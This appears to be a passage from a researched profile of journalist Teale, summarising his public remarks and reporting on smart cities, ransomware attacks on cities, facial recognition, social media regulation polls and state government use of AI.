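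Teale joked that if you ask ten people to define a smart city, you get 11 answers. He defined it as a city that uses technology, among other means, to become more liveable. It should be easier to get around and do everyday things there, and ideally the city would also cut its emissions. He later added that residents should be able to afford to live there.

He said a mayor could not just put up free Wi-Fi and declare the city smart, though he admitted doing so was easy and "politically expedient". Rachael objected that Wi-Fi on the New York subway had been life-changing for her. Teale conceded that small improvements matter, and said that getting a phone signal in Washington's metro tunnels was "the best thing ever". He also thought no city should ever consider the job finished, and compared this to NASA reaching the moon and then asking what it could do next.

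When Eric asked for the smartest city in the world, Teale suggested Singapore and Seoul. His reasons were that residents could do things like pay a water bill without visiting City Hall, and that the cities had invested in public transport and tried to reduce emissions and driving. He told the hosts that better waste and water management was far more tangible for residents than flying cars, and wondered whether bins might one day use sensors to tell recycling from general waste.

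He had no answer when Rachael asked what a city should make smart first. Schools, roads and public works compete for the same budget, he said, and mayors have to run for re-election every few years.

### Self-driving cars

Teale told the hosts that how people get around was one of his favourite subjects, and that self-driving cars were a very interesting opportunity "dogged by a lot of hype". Companies kept saying the cars would be ready soon. The ride-hailing company Lyft had promised them for 2021, and he said that would not happen.

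He thought both the technology and the law had to change. He considered the technology immature because, in his view, nobody yet knew whether a computer could react to all kinds of obstacles as a human driver can. He said states were "trying their best" with a patchwork of rules, but that a federal law would make a big difference.

Eric then asked whether Teale was speaking specifically about autonomous driving, and he said yes. His answer therefore doesn't establish a position on the preemption of state AI laws, which Congress took up four years later. He also did not say whether a federal law on autonomous vehicles should override state rules or set a minimum that states could add to.

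### Ransomware and the cities that paid

Eric asked how mayors and city councils think about cybersecurity when they put services online, and Teale replied that "frankly they don't think about it enough". He said officials can see a pothole and know what to do about it, but cybersecurity is intangible. His example was Atlanta, which suffered a ransomware attack in 2018. (Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays.) As he remembered it, the mayor said afterwards that the city had not expected an attack and so had not invested enough. He said other cities might have a basic protection plan and a technician who fixes computers, but he thought sophisticated hackers would get through immediately.

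Rachael suggested that cities generally pay the ransom. Teale said the record was mixed:

- Florence, Alabama, paid about $300,000 to try to stop hackers from publishing its data.
- Knoxville, Tennessee, did not pay after an attack in 2020.
- New Orleans did not pay after an attack in late 2019.

The US Conference of Mayors had also passed a resolution against paying. Three cities are too few to show what most do, so Rachael may still have been right. Eric argued that attackers would go elsewhere if no city paid, but that once one or two did, attackers would have reason to target them all. Teale agreed with the first point and didn't dispute the second.

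Teale held up New Orleans as a model of a well-prepared city. It had invested in protection, practised its response and backed up its data regularly, and the National Guard and state police came in to help. It still had to replace old equipment, and he thought it had used up its insurance policy, but he said the damage could have been far worse. When Eric pressed him to estimate how many cities prepare that well, Teale said he was reluctant to guess, but that it was probably "not many". Officials in St. Paul gave him a similar account of preparation and help from the Guard when he covered the attack there in 2025.

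Teale passed on an argument that cities would gain federal protection by moving their websites to .gov addresses, though he was unsure how feasible it was. Eric replied that a .gov address doesn't provide protection. He said that at most it means the federal government has to help, and that the government wouldn't be able to. Teale accepted the correction.

The two also differed on what the federal government should do. Eric wanted it to hold foreign countries responsible for attacks launched from their territory. Teale thought it could do most by training cities and giving them playbooks, with the Department of Homeland Security taking the lead. When Eric said cities could write a playbook themselves based on what New Orleans had done, Teale pointed to groups such as the National League of Cities, which hold regular meetings for that kind of exchange.

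Teale was enthusiastic about another of Eric's suggestions, that local security experts could donate a few hours a month to their city. He compared it to a lawyer taking a case for free. Eric raised the problem of legal liability, which Teale thought cities could overcome if they had the will.

A former FBI specialist had also told Teale about hackers who lock a city's data and then offer to help protect its systems for a further fee. Teale called this "shameless". When asked what a mayor should do about such attackers, he said he didn't know, but that investing before an attack, as New Orleans had, was "the smart thing". When Rachael asked at the end whether he was optimistic, he said he hoped cities would learn from each other's attacks, but with pandemic budgets so tight he expected that "some will, some won't".

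### Cameras and facial recognition

The hosts were more relaxed than Teale about surveillance. Rachael asked whether cities should loosen privacy protections to get more from their cameras, for example to find someone with dementia who had wandered off. Eric said he was fine with cameras everywhere because he wanted protection from crime.

Teale said the idea sounded good in principle, but facial recognition and similar tools were discriminating against people of colour. San Diego had put cameras in its streetlights to monitor traffic and events, and he said a "torrent of criticism" had more or less ended the programme. He thought the technology, like self-driving cars, was not ready for cities to rely on. This is his clearest known opinion about harm from an AI system, although he did not call facial recognition AI.

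### The social media poll

During his year at Morning Consult, Teale appeared on That Tech Pod to discuss the poll in which 56% of US adults supported government regulation of social media companies. Milstein and Schulte's description of the episode, *Research Finds Over Half of US Adults Support Gov't Regulation*, includes that finding and the rise since an October survey, but none of Teale's remarks.

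The October survey was probably the one behind his story *Facebook's Whistleblower Said the Company Does Too Little to Protect Users* (2021), in which 52% of respondents favoured regulation. If so, he recorded the undated episode between late October 2021 and July 2022, when he left the company.

Morning Consult (2021) asked that October whether people supported or opposed "government regulation of social media companies", without saying what the regulation would do. More specific proposals in the same story were more popular: 77% wanted stronger protections for children, and 68% wanted a law requiring Facebook to publish its internal research. The 56% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much support any particular law would have.

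Raising the minimum age for an account had 69% support, but Sean Blair, a marketing professor at Georgetown University, told Teale for the story that people would always find ways around such limits. Neither the story nor the episode description includes Teale's own view on whether there should be more regulation.

Poll results on this subject also depend heavily on the question asked. In early 2026, Change Research's *Where Americans Stand on Social Media Regulation* reported that Americans wanted the government to stay out of regulating social media. Change Research was a different pollster and asked its own questions, so the result doesn't show that opinion had reversed.

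### The December 2024 editor's note

In December 2024 Route Fifty published a note, *A change at Route Fifty*, announcing its new focus on technology. Most of it uses "we" for the site, but the last paragraph invites readers to email "me" at Teale's GovExec address with ideas for coverage. He therefore seems to have written it, though it is closer to a statement of the site's plans than a personal opinion piece.

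Teale argues in the note that the federal government may get the headlines for emerging technologies, but that states and localities "often are out in front". He gives no examples and doesn't compare the two. He was also writing for people who run state and local governments, who were likely to enjoy hearing it. The claim is easier to defend for lawmaking, since states had passed data privacy laws while Congress had not, but the note was mainly about how governments use technology. He was more sober about the difficulties states and localities faced. They had to fend off cyberattacks, replace old systems and protect children from the worst of social media, all with limited money and staff.

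The note said governments were experimenting a great deal with AI but had "a long way to go" before generative AI tools were widely used. That assessment is now out of date. In *Generative AI in the States*, a presentation that February, Robinson (2025) listed AI and related automation second among state chief information officers' priorities for the year, behind cybersecurity. By October 2025 the states had found more than 100 uses for generative AI, according to a NASCIO survey that Teale covered.

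Interest has also moved on to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. In March 2026 Harvard Kennedy School's *The Data-Smart City Pod* released an episode called "Agentic AI Comes to City Hall". Generative AI in government is no longer mostly experimental, but none of this shows what share of government employees use these tools, and small towns may be well behind the states and large counties.

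### Panels and posts

Teale also moderated a Route Fifty panel on AI on 20 June 2024 with Katy Ruckle, Washington state's chief privacy officer; Nishant Shah, Maryland's senior adviser for responsible AI; and Santiago Garces, Boston's chief information officer. They discussed how to balance innovation with effective governance, according to WaTech's *Katy Ruckle represents Washington on a national AI panel*.

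He later hosted an episode of GovExec TV about generative AI in the states, with Doug Robinson of NASCIO and Alan Shark of George Mason University. The National Academy of Public Administration republished it as a podcast on 24 February 2025. The episode's promotional description calls states "laboratories of innovation", similar to the phrase that Republican governors used against the AI moratorium later that year. There is no sign that Teale chose the wording.

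GovExec's page for the episode, *AI in the Public Sector*, lists him as managing editor, while its page for the June 2024 panel still calls him a staff reporter. If GovExec hasn't updated the episode page, he was probably managing editor by February 2025, well before his Bluesky profile shows the title.

Teale moderated another Route Fifty panel, probably in autumn 2025, on public services, with officials from Baltimore, Maryland and Loudoun County, Virginia, and a director from the company Granicus. On 24 November he posted a story from a Route Fifty event on the "any door" approach to services, which may have been the same event. His questions would be weak evidence of his own views, because a moderator's job is to draw out other people's.

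Most of Teale's Bluesky posts from October to December 2025 summarise the stories they link to, but a few go slightly further. When Congress revived the cybersecurity grants that November, he added "For now", a fair warning, since the extension was temporary. He also wrote that generative AI use in state government was "only going to accelerate", which could be his own forecast or a summary of what NASCIO had found.

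### AI alignment and catastrophic risk

Teale has made no known public statement about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Neither subject comes up in the Forcepoint interview, the editor's note, the Bluesky posts or the descriptions of his panels.

Six of the 23 Bluesky posts link to stories in Route Fifty's AI section, and the risks they mention are more immediate. In one, Teale describes school leaders' worries about cheating, phishing, deepfakes and misinformation. In another, he relays a warning from the think tank New America that AI could "entrench the status quo" in government. In both, he was reporting other people's concerns, as he was when he covered Schumer's letter in 2026.
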